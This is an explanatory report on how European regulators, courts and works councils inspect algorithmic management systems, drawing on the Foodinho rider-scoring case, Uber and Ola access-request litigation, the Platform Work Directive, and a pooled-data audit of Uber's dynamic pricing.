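# Inspecting algorithmic management: how labour inspectors, data regulators, courts and works councils audit decision systems already in use

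## What algorithmic management is and who inspects it

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers, fully or in part. It first drew attention on platforms, which are companies that organise work such as food delivery or ride-hailing through an app or website, and it has since spread to offices, warehouses and banks. In Europe, labour inspectorates, data protection authorities, courts and works councils have had to find out how particular systems affect workers. They examine software that is already in use, and the company using it controls most of the evidence.

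### One rider's week

Glovo, a delivery company based in Spain, is an unusually well-documented example. Its Italian company, Foodinho, had 36,545 active riders in 2022. Inspectors examined its systems in 2022 and 2023, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, published the findings in *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024). A Glovo rider's week in Florence at that time would have gone roughly as follows.

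The app opens the calendar of delivery slots every Monday and Thursday at 16:00. Riders with a higher "excellence score" can book earlier. In Rome and Milan, at least, riders filled some slots every day, and those with low scores had to choose from what remained.

The score covers the rider's last 28 days on the platform, with recent days counting for more. It has four components, each scored from 0 to 5, and their weights differ from city to city. In Florence, orders delivered counted for 45%, customer ratings for 33%, work in high-demand slots for 17% and the record of no-shows (slots booked but not worked) for 5%. High-demand slots came to six hours a week, generally Saturday and Sunday dinner. A Florence rider who never worked those slots but had full marks on everything else would reach 4.15 out of 5. The software then stretches the results across the city, which can turn a small gap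 in raw marks into a large one. If the lowest rider has 4 and the highest has 5, the 4 becomes a 0. A rider's place in the queue therefore depends on how everyone else in Florence has done.

Once the slot begins, the app assigns orders. According to Foodinho, the software takes account of the pick-up and delivery points, the vehicle and its range, other orders from the same shop, the rider's phone charge and the cash the rider is carrying. The app records the rider's position throughout, even in the background, and staff can follow riders on a live map. Foodinho told the inspectors that it needed the location data to calculate earnings. The company could also withdraw a slot's guaranteed payment when orders had to go to another rider.

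Later in the week the rider's account stops working. The system blocks accounts automatically for reasons such as an expired document or customers' cash that the rider has yet to pay in. The rider receives an email, pays in the cash or sends the document, and a member of staff reopens the account. Deactivation is more serious. The rider has six days to answer an allegation, such as fraud, while the account stays suspended. If the answer doesn't persuade Foodinho, it closes the account, usually for good. For 2022, the Garante counted 6,369 deactivations and 53,861 blocks, with about three blocks for every two active riders.

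### Functions and spread

The rider's week contains the main functions of algorithmic management: assignment of slots and orders, scoring, pay, monitoring and discipline. Researchers often define the practice more abstractly. In *The Algorithmic Management of Work and its Implications in Different Contexts*, Baiocco, Fernández-Macías and colleagues (2022) define it as the use of computer-programmed procedures to coordinate labour in an organisation, and see it as a continuation of older methods such as bureaucracy and scientific management. They also argue that full automation does not occur in practice, since people still design the rules, repair the software and handle exceptions. A company can therefore nearly always point to a human somewhere in the process, but an inspector learns very little from this about who makes a given decision.

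About 43 million people in the European Union work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Platforms can control desk workers just as closely. Eurofound, the EU agency for research on living and working conditions, surveyed almost 4,000 people in 15 countries who do remote work through online platforms, including software developers and teachers. In its *Algorithmic control* (2026), 78% reported time tracking, and 43% worked under what the agency classes as comprehensive control, which combines heavy surveillance, rankings, restricted choice of tasks and sanctions. Between 20% and 27% used platforms that immediately suspend or dismiss workers whose work falls below a threshold.

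Figures for ordinary workplaces vary widely. The newest come from Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), which draws on a 2024 survey. In that survey, 19% of EU employees said that a computer program monitors their performance, 18% that one allocates their tasks and 10% that one determines their working hours. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports more automated scheduling, with schedules allocated automatically for 24% of workers and tasks for 21%. Managers give much higher figures. When the OECD asked more than 6,000 of them whether their firm used at least one of 15 kinds of tool, 90% in the United States said yes, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan.

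Much of the gap comes from what each survey counts and whom it asks. In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a study for the European Parliament, De Micheli, Dente and colleagues (2025) cite one estimate of 42.3% of workers and another of 14.5% of firms, and advise caution with both. Workers may also not know whether these tools are used. In UNI Europa's *Algorithmic management*, a survey by a federation of service-sector unions, 34% of respondents did not know whether their workplace used them at all. Most of them worked in IT and telecommunications, where one might expect people to know. No single percentage deserves much weight, but the practice has clearly spread well beyond delivery apps.

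### The four outside bodies

Four kinds of outside body, meaning bodies that neither built nor run the system, examine algorithmic management.

A labour inspectorate enforces the law on employment, pay, hours and safety at work. It examines whether the software directs people as an employer would, and whether the hours and pace it sets are lawful and safe. Its powers differ by country, but it can typically order a company to correct a breach and impose or propose a fine.

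A data protection authority checks which personal data the system uses, what the company has told workers about it, and whether software alone makes decisions that significantly affect them. It can fine a company, forbid a use of data and order changes to the system. Italy's authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho 2.6 million euros in 2021, according to Wikilabour's *Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, Ordinanza ingiunzione 10 giugno 2021* (2021). It later fined the company another 5 million euros, according to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024).

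A court decides the questions a dispute raises, such as whether a rider is really an employee, whether a deactivation was lawful, or whether a score discriminates. It can award money, order a company to disclose information, and uphold or annul an authority's decisions. Courts can interpret the same facts differently. According to Eurofound's *Platform work* (2025), judges in France, Italy and Spain have treated algorithmic direction as a sign of employment, while top courts in Sweden and Hungary have ruled against employee status, partly because they saw no direct hierarchical control.

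A works council, elected by a company's employees, wants to know what a system will record and how managers will use the results, ideally before the company switches it on. It has rights to information and consultation. Where it also has co-determination rights, it can block a measure until it agrees or an arbitration body decides. Riders whom a platform treats as self-employed usually have no works council.

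These bodies often examine different aspects of the same software, and De Micheli and colleagues found little coordination among the public authorities. The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers rights to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, but only four met the deadline (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Most inspections so far have therefore relied on older law.

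### Four separate questions

An outside body can ask four things about a system, and an answer to one seldom settles another.

An inspection can examine what the system does: which data go in, what rule the software applies and what comes out. For Foodinho's score, that means the components, their weights and how the scores are rescaled across the city. Someone with access to the code and the database can in principle establish all of this.

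Every weight in a scoring system is a company's choice about what to reward, so an inspector has to compare the company's explanation of the system with the weights it set. Foodinho explained the no-show component as a protection for other riders, who could have used the empty slot. That aim is reasonable, but in Florence the component carried 5% of the score and the number of orders delivered carried 45%, so the aim accounts for only a small part of the design.

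A system's effects, such as who ends up with fewer shifts, lower pay or a closed account, cannot be determined from the formula alone because they depend on how riders live and work. The Garante used Foodinho's own table of how full each slot was to reject the company's claim that riders choose their slots freely. The table is good evidence that low scorers lose opportunities, but it does not show which riders have low scores. The Garante also warned that customer ratings and delivery metrics could disadvantage people by age, sex or health, but it inferred this from the design of the score, not from a measured difference between groups.

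The final question is whether a human can change the decision. Meaningful human review requires a person with the authority, competence and information to reach a different outcome. Foodinho's software blocked riders' access to work before a member of staff looked at their documents.

### Why the answers are hard to get

Companies treat parts of their systems as trade secrets, and the law partly supports them. When a court in Palermo ordered Foodinho in 2023 to inform trade unions about its automated systems, it exempted information protected by industrial or commercial secrecy. In its first case, even the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, got only a partial account of how Foodinho's algorithms worked, according to its English summary of the 2021 order.

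The software also changes, sometimes faster than the proceedings, so a finding about such a score needs a date. *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, by the law firm Portolano, describes five elements in the score behind the 2021 order: 35% for high-demand hours, 35% for productivity on the platform, 15% for customers' ratings, 10% for orders delivered and 5% for ratings from restaurants and other partners. By early 2023 the score had four elements, and in Florence the weight given to orders delivered had risen from 10% to 45%. A year later Foodinho was proposing to drop the stretching step as well.

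Any account of the score also has to specify the city, because each city had its own weights. An inspector who had reconstructed the Florence score could not assume that a rider in Milan faced the same one.

Inspection is also harder when another company owns the software. Glovo's Spanish company owned and ran the platform and supplied it to the whole group, so Foodinho argued that the Garante had no competence over how it worked. The Garante rejected this because Foodinho itself decided why and how to use Italian riders' data. Having competence did not give inspectors access to anyone who fully understood the software. In July 2023 they found a value called "rating" travelling between the app and the back end (the servers and databases behind it), and Foodinho could not at first explain what it meant. It was left over from an earlier version and fixed at 4.5 for every rider. The system also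 listed "Bad rating" and "Many reassignments" as possible reasons for blocking an account, although Foodinho said it never used either in Italy. An outsider would have needed to examine the software to find the rating, and to question local staff to avoid wrongly concluding that Italian riders were blocked for those reasons.

The mathematics behind all this is simple. The excellence score is a weighted average, and the blocks follow rules such as "if the document has expired, suspend the account". Eurofound distinguishes fixed rules like these, which people write and can usually trace, from machine learning, in which software finds its own patterns in data and even its developers may struggle to explain a result. Platforms use both. The OECD notes that many management tools are not AI at all, so laws written for AI, such as the EU's AI Act, cover only some of them. Yet even a rule that any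 programmer could read is opaque to a rider who has never seen it. Among managers who use such tools, 27% told the OECD that they or their firms had a problem following the logic of the decisions.

Algorithmic management is nevertheless one of the better areas in which to study the oversight of AI and other automated systems after deployment. Authorities have repeatedly inspected systems in use and imposed real penalties, even though the companies had the money and motive to resist. They have also published their reasoning. In its 2024 decision, the Garante set out Foodinho's defence at length alongside its own replies, so readers can judge the inspectors as well as the company.

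The Foodinho case also gives an idea of how long enforcement takes. The Garante first inspected the company in July 2019 and issued its order in June 2021. A court in Milan annulled the order in 2022, and Italy's highest court overturned that judgment in September 2023. The order became final only because Foodinho did not take the case further, and by then the company had replaced the score the inspectors had examined.

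## What an outside body may demand to see

Foodinho had to open its systems to the Garante's inspectors because European data protection law gives regulators the power to demand access. A rider has weaker rights and can demand a copy of the data the company holds about them and, for some decisions, an explanation. The rights of unions and works councils vary from country to country. Most laws in this area oblige a company to describe its system, but few let anyone examine it, so what an outside body can see depends largely on who is asking and on what legal ground.

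### What one worker can obtain

The GDPR protects anyone whose data a company handles, so a platform cannot avoid it by treating its riders as self-employed. Under Article 15, a rider can make an access request, which the company must normally answer within a month and free of charge. The rider gets a copy of their personal data, which for a delivery app can include location records, customer ratings and scores the company has calculated. The company must also say why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it expects to keep it.

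Article 15 also requires a company that makes automated decisions to give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain the likely consequences. This duty applies to decisions covered by Article 22, which are those based solely on automated processing that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or on consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

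A company can therefore resist a request for an explanation by pointing to a human who took part in the decision. Drivers tested this argument in a series of court cases in Amsterdam against Uber and Ola, a smaller ride-hailing company. Most of the drivers worked in the United Kingdom, and the App Drivers & Couriers Union supported them.

In March 2021 the district court mostly accepted that Uber did not have to give ten drivers the data they had requested for use in employment matters, according to *Dutch court clarifies the limits to the right of access*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. The Ola drivers did better. The court found their request for all their personal data too general, as Eurofound records, but it ordered Ola to hand over anonymised passenger ratings and the data behind each driver's "earning profile" and "fraud probability score". Ola also had to explain the logic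 of a fully automated decision about deductions from drivers' pay. No Dutch court had recognised such a right before, according to the legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021). The UK Human Rights Blog (2021) reported that the drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, knew of no earlier case anywhere in which a court had found workers subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

The appeal court went much further in three judgments of 4 April 2023. One group of Uber drivers had asked how the company matched drivers with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated average ratings. A second group had asked why Uber closed their accounts for alleged fraud. The Ola drivers had asked about the fraud score, the earning profile and the allocation of rides. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the three judgments, the court granted most of these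 requests and refused the request of one driver.

Both companies now had to disclose the factors behind a decision and their respective weights "at an aggregated level", in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The judgments settled an academic dispute over Article 15, at least in Amsterdam. Metikoš reads them as requiring an explanation of the actual decision, whereas some scholars had argued that the article requires only a general description of how a system works, which a company could write before making any decisions.

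The court was stricter about which decisions qualify, limiting the right to those made by software alone. Metikoš criticises this limit, arguing that the English and French texts of the GDPR allow a wider reading and that Austria's data protection authority had adopted one in 2020, when it granted an explanation of a partly automated decision. His practical objection is stronger. An algorithm can decisively influence a decision that a human formally takes, and the worker has just as much reason to want an explanation. The Amsterdam court reduced the problem by treating Uber's human reviews of deactivations as largely symbolic, but that approach requires a new argument about the facts in each case.

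Winning an order did not guarantee useful data. Uber had answered some requests with PDF files, and the court held that a PDF is not a "machine-readable" format, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the first Uber judgment. The format matters to anyone analysing thousands of trips. The court gave Uber one month to comply or face a penalty. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had failed to comply and set the penalty at 584,000 euros, according to Eurofound. That December the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber 10 million euros over related failings. The authority found in its *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023) that Uber had offered drivers its guidance notes only in English and had answered access requests in a form that was not easily accessible. It also faulted the digital form drivers used to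 make their requests.

### How much of the logic a company must explain

The EU's highest court took up the same clause of Article 15 in a dispute over a phone contract. An Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because a credit assessment company, Dun & Bradstreet, had scored her as a poor risk. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the score. The company argued that this was a trade secret and lost in court in 2019, but it gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that the company had already done enough.

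CK went back to court, and the judge in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what a sufficient answer would contain. The expert listed CK's own data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her on each factor, and the intervals within which different inputs receive the same value. The expert also wanted CK to have a list of scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other information. A check was justified because the information Dun & Bradstreet had sent CK showed her credit standing as very good, although the actual profiling had led to the refusal.

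In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how, even if the process is complex. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because most people could not follow them. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the score Dun & Bradstreet reported to CK differed from the one it had used, the company also had to explain the difference.

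The ruling interprets the same words that riders and drivers rely on, and Foodinho's excellence score illustrates what it could mean for them. The Florence rider has full marks on everything except high-demand slots, which gives a raw score of 4.15 out of 5. Each extra mark for high-demand slots would add 0.17. If the lowest raw score in the city is 4, the highest is 5, and the software stretches that range evenly to run from 0 to 5, the rider's 4.15 becomes 0.75. One more mark would raise it to 1.6. Such an explanation fits into a few lines, and the rider can see from it what to do differently. It uses two facts about other riders, the lowest and highest raw scores, and need not identify either person.

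The rider still could not tell whether the company had calculated everyone's score by the same rule. The Vienna expert's list of other people's scores was an attempt to solve this problem, but the Court of Justice did not give CK a right to see it. Where an explanation involves other people's data, the company has to show the protected material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. So a worker can obtain an account of the decision, but will often need someone with greater powers to verify it.

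### What regulators and inspectors can obtain

Data protection authorities get their inspection powers mainly from Article 58 of the GDPR. They can order a company to supply any information they need, conduct an audit, and obtain access to all the personal data in a system. They can also enter the company's premises and examine its equipment, subject to national rules on procedure. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 20 million euros or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

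A data protection authority's power to inspect is the strongest general right of inspection in European law on algorithmic management. With access to the whole database, an authority can compare people, recalculate scores and check whether the rule in the company's explanation produces the results in its records, none of which CK could do. The authority's staff have a duty of professional secrecy, so they can examine confidential material without making it public. The power covers only data protection, so an authority cannot use it to settle whether a rider is really an employee.

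The International Labour Organization's Labour Inspection Convention of 1947 allows labour inspectors to enter workplaces without notice, question staff, and demand the documents that labour law requires an employer to keep. Wage books and timesheets easily met that last condition, but a scoring formula or a record of software changes meets it only if national law requires the company to keep one. Many countries give their inspectors wider powers, but a duty to document an algorithm still makes a real difference to what they can demand.

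### Italy and Spain

Italy created such a duty in 2022. Article 1-bis of Legislative Decree 152/1997 covers systems that give "relevant indications" for hiring, managing or dismissing workers, assigning their tasks, or monitoring and evaluating them. The employer, or the company that commissions the work, had to disclose:

- the aspects of the working relationship that the system affects
- its purposes
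- its logic and how it operates
- the categories of data and main parameters used to program or train it, including the mechanisms for evaluating performance
- the controls on automated decisions, any procedures for correcting them, and who is responsible for quality management
- its accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, how the company measures these, and any potentially discriminatory effects of the measures

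The last two items on Italy's list are unusual because they required a company to have measured its system. A company could comply with the GDPR's rules on explanations without publishing any figure for accuracy. The company had to give the information to workers and to union representatives in the workplace, or to the main unions' local branches if the workplace had no such representatives. The labour ministry and the national labour inspectorate could also ask for it.

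In May 2023 the Italian government narrowed the article by decree, inserting the word *integralmente* so that the duty applied only to "fully" automated systems. The original wording had covered software that only advises a manager, and the labour ministry had told employers in 2022 that the duty applied even where a human played an accessory part. After the change, a company could argue that a single human step took its system outside the rule. The amendment also fits poorly with the rest of the sentence, which refers to systems that provide "indications", presumably to a person. The decree also exempted systems protected by industrial or commercial secrecy.

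Foodinho lost two cases under Article 1-bis soon afterwards. Unions had asked the company about its automated systems and, dissatisfied with its response, used a fast Italian court procedure against anti-union conduct. A court in Palermo ordered disclosure in June 2023, and one in Turin did so in August. The amended article still applied to the delivery platform, even though Foodinho's staff handled some steps, such as reopening blocked accounts. However, the exemption for secrets limited what the unions could get in Palermo. Under an order of this kind, the company must write a document and initially decides which parts of it are secret.

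Spain's Rider Law of 2021 has a wider reach. It gives works councils the right to learn the "parameters, rules and instructions" on which algorithms or AI systems are based, if these affect decisions that may influence working conditions or whether someone gets or keeps a job. The rule expressly includes profiling. For a score like Foodinho's, the parameters would include the components and their weights, and the rules would include how the software stretches the results and the conditions for blocking an account.

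The Spanish wording has no equivalent of "fully", so it covers software that only influences a human's decision. Despite the law's name, the duty to inform applies to any employer that uses such systems in employment decisions, and only the presumption that riders are employees is limited to delivery, according to a Spanish colleague at Parekh and Bell's law firm whom they cite in *EU Platform Work Directive*. A bank or supermarket that uses such systems therefore has the same duty. The information goes to elected representatives, so workers without them gain nothing from the rule. The rule also gives representatives no right to test what the company tells them or to see how the system has affected different groups.

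### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's new law for platforms, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), combines elements of all these rules. Its most useful feature for inspectors is its definition of an "automated decision-making system" as one that takes *or supports* decisions with significant effects on platform workers. Whether a human took part, which was so important in Amsterdam, therefore no longer determines whether a platform owes an explanation. The main duties to provide information are as follows.

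| Article | What the platform must provide | Who receives it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Its assessment of the risks that its use of personal data poses to people's rights | Workers' representatives |
| 9 | What it monitors and why; which decisions software takes or supports; the main parameters and their relative importance; the grounds for suspending accounts or refusing pay | Workers by their first working day, before relevant changes and on request; representatives before use, before relevant changes and on request; authorities on request |
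| 10 | Information on its evaluation, at least every two years, of how individual decisions affect workers | Representatives automatically; workers and authorities on request |
| 11 | An explanation of an individual decision; written reasons for serious ones, such as closing an account; a reply to a request for review within two weeks | The worker; representatives can request a review on the worker's behalf |
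| 17 | The number of workers by activity and status, the standard terms, and the intermediaries it uses; on request, average hours and income | Authorities and representatives, with updates at least every six months for larger platforms |
| 21 | Any relevant evidence in its control | A court or authority that orders it during proceedings |

Article 9 would have given the Garante a better start with Foodinho, because the components of the excellence score are plainly "main parameters" and their weights are the parameters' "relative importance". Platforms must also give notice before a change that affects working conditions, so an inspector who collects the notices can work out which version of a score applied on a given date. The article does not require a platform to hand over its code, exact formula or database, so an inspector who wants to check whether a notice is true still has to use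 Article 58 of the GDPR, a national inspection power or an order for evidence.

The evaluation under Article 10 covers effects, including equal treatment, that a description of the formula cannot show. The platform carries it out itself, with workers' representatives involved. The Directive sets no method or minimum sample and does not require the platform to publish the result. A platform could rely on a few interviews, or it could compare shifts and earnings across groups of workers. Authorities will probably have to ask for the underlying figures to find out which it did. The staff in charge must have the authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing that job.

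Article 10 also requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. Foodinho's automatic blocks appear incompatible with this. Article 11 adds a right of review, but its deadlines conflict. A platform has two weeks from a worker's request to reply, but it must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it. If a worker asks for a review ten days after the decision, the deadline for correction can expire before the deadline for the reply. National laws will need to resolve this conflict.

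Workers' representatives can bring in an expert if they need one to examine a new system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the reasonable cost. This may help a union faced with a technical document more than further disclosure would. Representatives of self-employed riders do not have the same right. They can receive the information under Articles 8, 9 and 10 and request reviews under Article 11, but only to protect those riders' personal data. Whether a rider is an employee therefore still affects who can afford to check the algorithm.

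Subcontracting creates another gap. The company that signs a courier's contract may have no control over the app that directs the work. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) treats this as a structural problem in German food delivery. The Directive requires governments to give subcontracted workers the same protection and requires platforms to name the intermediaries they use. Germany's Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, has proposed the simpler solution of making food delivery platforms employ their workers directly.

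Two kinds of authority share enforcement. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 of the Directive as far as these concern data protection, and can impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. Article 7 prohibits certain uses of data, such as inferring a worker's state of health or collecting data while the worker is neither working nor offering to work. Other authorities, often labour inspectorates, deal with employment status and working conditions, and each country sets the penalties. The authorities must exchange relevant information, including what they find during inspections. This exchange is a sensible answer to the lack of coordination De Micheli and colleagues described, provided the authorities have staff who can use the information. Governments must provide training and technical expertise, but the Directive ties that duty to finding platforms that misclassify their workers.

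Article 21 of the Directive requires that both courts and authorities be able to order a platform to disclose evidence, but it guarantees only courts the power to order disclosure of confidential evidence. A country can give its inspectorate the same power. If it does not, a platform can label a document confidential, and the inspectorate must then find another legal basis or go to a judge.

### Which countries have put the Directive into force

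Very few countries have yet given anyone these rights. A directive binds governments, and a private company generally has no duties under it until a country writes it into national law. Haász (2026), in the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, cites EUobserver's count that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the December 2026 deadline. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli, writing for Human Rights Watch, had named only three of these countries, leaving out Lithuania.

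Countries left out of these counts may still have relevant law. Haász reports that Malta and Cyprus already had rules on the employment status of platform workers, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the Directive. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans. Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. France had started drafting, but its labour minister had said that it would be late. Stawiska reports a worry among unions that some governments will use the Directive to weaken existing labour law. The Directive forbids governments to treat it as grounds for lowering the general level of protection.

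In January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an "establishment" that can elect its own works council. Parekh and Bell's German colleague points out that the usual recipient of information under the Directive may therefore not exist. Parekh and Bell expect that platforms in Ireland, where many companies do not recognise unions, will often inform workers directly. The Directive permits this where there are no representatives, but each worker then receives a notice and has no expert to examine it.

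The European Commission responded on deadline day by urging governments to adopt the rules "swiftly, fully and effectively", in the words of Executive Vice-President Roxana Mînzatu, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). Legal action normally begins with a letter of formal notice, and the government has two months to reply. The Commission sent such letters in September over late energy and other laws, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026). Fines can follow, but slowly. Simet and Bacciarelli note that Germany was fined 34 million euros in 2025 for its late adoption of a whistle-blower law that had been due in 2021.

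### The companies' case for secrecy

Platforms have serious reasons for keeping parts of their systems confidential. Someone who knows exactly what triggers a fraud alert can stay just below the threshold. A competitor could copy a good method of matching drivers with passengers without paying to develop it. Data about one worker also often include data about somebody else, such as the passenger who left a bad rating.

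In the 2023 appeals, Uber and Ola argued for withholding information about their fraud-detection systems because drivers might learn to evade them. According to Fountain Court, the barristers' chambers of a lawyer who advised the drivers' side, the court considered withholding it disproportionate, given the harm of unexplained automated dismissals. The court's view seems right for the information it ordered the companies to disclose. A driver can learn that cancelled trips counted heavily towards a fraud score without learning how many cancellations trigger an alert. The companies would have had a better case for withholding the thresholds.

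The risk of gaming is a much weaker reason to hide an incentive. A Foodinho rider who learns how much high-demand slots count towards the score and works more weekends has done what the company wanted. If riders can raise their scores without providing better service, the score measures the wrong thing, and the company has reason to correct it whether or not it publishes the formula.

EU law protects a trade secret only if the information is secret, has commercial value because it is secret, and the company has taken reasonable steps to protect it. A proprietary method of predicting demand could easily qualify. The weights in a rider's score are a harder case, particularly once the Platform Work Directive obliges a company to tell thousands of riders which parameters matter most. According to Metikoš, the Amsterdam court held that trade secrecy could not justify Uber and Ola withholding everything,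 because they could give a partial account that kept their secrets protected.

In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that information alleged to be a trade secret, or to contain other people's data, must go to the authority or court, which weighs the interests. The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because EU law requires a decision on the facts of each case. Italy's 2023 exemption for systems protected by trade secrecy has a similar defect. The judgment does not strike down that exemption, because the case concerned a person's rights under the GDPR, and Article 1-bis imposes a separate duty that is also owed to unions. But an Italian rider who makes a GDPR access request can rely on the judgment directly.

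The new procedure helps most where the authority can judge the claim itself. A company's lawyers can present an ordinary weighted average as a valuable invention, and an official who has never seen a scoring system may believe them. The Vienna court needed an expert even to list what it should ask for. The authority or court also has to weigh the interests case by case, which takes time, and a worker whose account has been closed may not be able to wait.

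Courts have accepted other people's privacy more readily than the other arguments against disclosure, though mostly as a reason to edit the data. Ola had to disclose passengers' ratings in anonymised form. Removing names may not be enough if a driver remembers who was in the car on a particular evening, so a company can reasonably group ratings or delay their release. Privacy is a weaker objection to a request from a data protection authority, which can examine everyone's records under its duty of secrecy. Unions have no general right to a platform's whole database, so one that wants to compare riders usually has to ask its members to each request their own records and then pool the results.

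## Gathering evidence from outside the company

Workers can pool the records they obtain through access requests to answer questions they couldn't answer from a single file. Researchers have copied trip records from drivers' accounts and reverse-engineered a delivery app to see what data it sends. None of these methods needs the company's cooperation or an official's powers. The European Trade Union Confederation now recommends such technical methods to its members, according to Eurofound's *European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) publishes guide on algorithmic management*.

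### Pooled access requests: Uber's pay in the UK

Uber changed how it pays British drivers in early 2023. Until then a fare depended on the distance and duration of the trip, and Uber kept a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%. Under "dynamic pricing", which began in London, Uber sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately for every trip. It has not disclosed all the factors it uses, but they include the time, the place and the chance that someone will cancel. Uber also stopped showing drivers what their passengers had paid, and barred them from asking. One driver who had asked a passenger learned that the passenger paid £64 for a trip that earned the driver £32.

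Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used access requests to find out what had changed. They worked with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that drivers can authorise to request and receive their data. The 258 drivers who took part had made over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024, at least 100,000 each year. The researchers knew of only one earlier large-scale audit of an algorithm that relied on access requests, a German project on credit scores.

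Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its back end. The researchers spent time in Worker Info Exchange's office learning what the columns meant, comparing Uber's guidance notes with drivers' weekly earnings reports and asking drivers and organisers whether their interpretation of the data made sense. They then wrote a program that cleaned and joined the tables, and ran it on a single laptop in that office. Before taking data away for the main analysis, they removed names and email addresses and replaced each driver's ID with a code. Fifteen drivers helped choose what to measure, and their complaints about unpaid waiting and hidden commission became two of the main questions.

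Hourly pay depends on what counts as an hour of work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal also counted the time a driver spends logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. For each week, the researchers added up the payments to and from each driver and divided the total by the hours worked under each definition. Over 2020–2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before paying for fuel, insurance and maintenance. The gap implies that they spent nearly half their time on the app waiting for a job.

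Uber's share of the fare, known as the take rate, was harder to calculate. Trips and payments were in separate tables with no common trip number, so the researchers matched them by time. They then compared the driver's payment with a field called "original fare", after confirming with drivers that it showed what the passenger had paid. On the £64 trip, Uber's take rate was 50%.

The main results before and after dynamic pricing were as follows.

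| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting (adjusted for inflation) | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting (adjusted for inflation) | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's revenue after paying the driver, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it. Hourly pay fell by 14% when waiting time is included, but by only 3% for the time Uber counts as work. Most of the loss therefore came from longer waits, which could result from Uber recruiting more drivers as well as from its pricing. The researchers also adjusted for inflation with the retail prices index, which usually rises faster than the consumer prices index, the UK's main measure. Using the consumer prices index instead could remove much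 of the 3% fall.

Uber's share of the fare also needs care, because the mean and median can differ. Suppose Uber takes 29% of three fares and 45% of a fourth, and loses 7% on a fifth because the driver's pay exceeds the fare. The mean is 25% and the median is 29%. Real trips varied at least this much, with Uber keeping more than half of some fares and making a loss on others. The University of Oxford's press release about the study, *New Oxford research reveals Uber’s algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse* (2025), reports that the commission rose from around 25% to 29% but doesn't mention that the mean was unchanged.

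Uber also took a higher percentage of expensive fares. If it keeps 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, the two percentages average 25%, but Uber has kept £17 out of £50, or 34%. This is how its revenue per hour could grow by 38% while its mean percentage stayed the same. Some of that growth may be inflation, because the comparison runs from 2020–2022 to 2023–2024 and Binns and colleagues do not state whether they adjusted for it.

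An average can also change because different people are driving, so the researchers followed 114 drivers with records from both the year before and the year after the change. Hourly pay including waiting time fell for 93 of them and rose for 21, although the two groups had earned similar amounts before. The average for all 114 fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this £1.45 drop larger than the one across the whole sample, even though that drop was £3.14. The two comparisons probably treat inflation differently.

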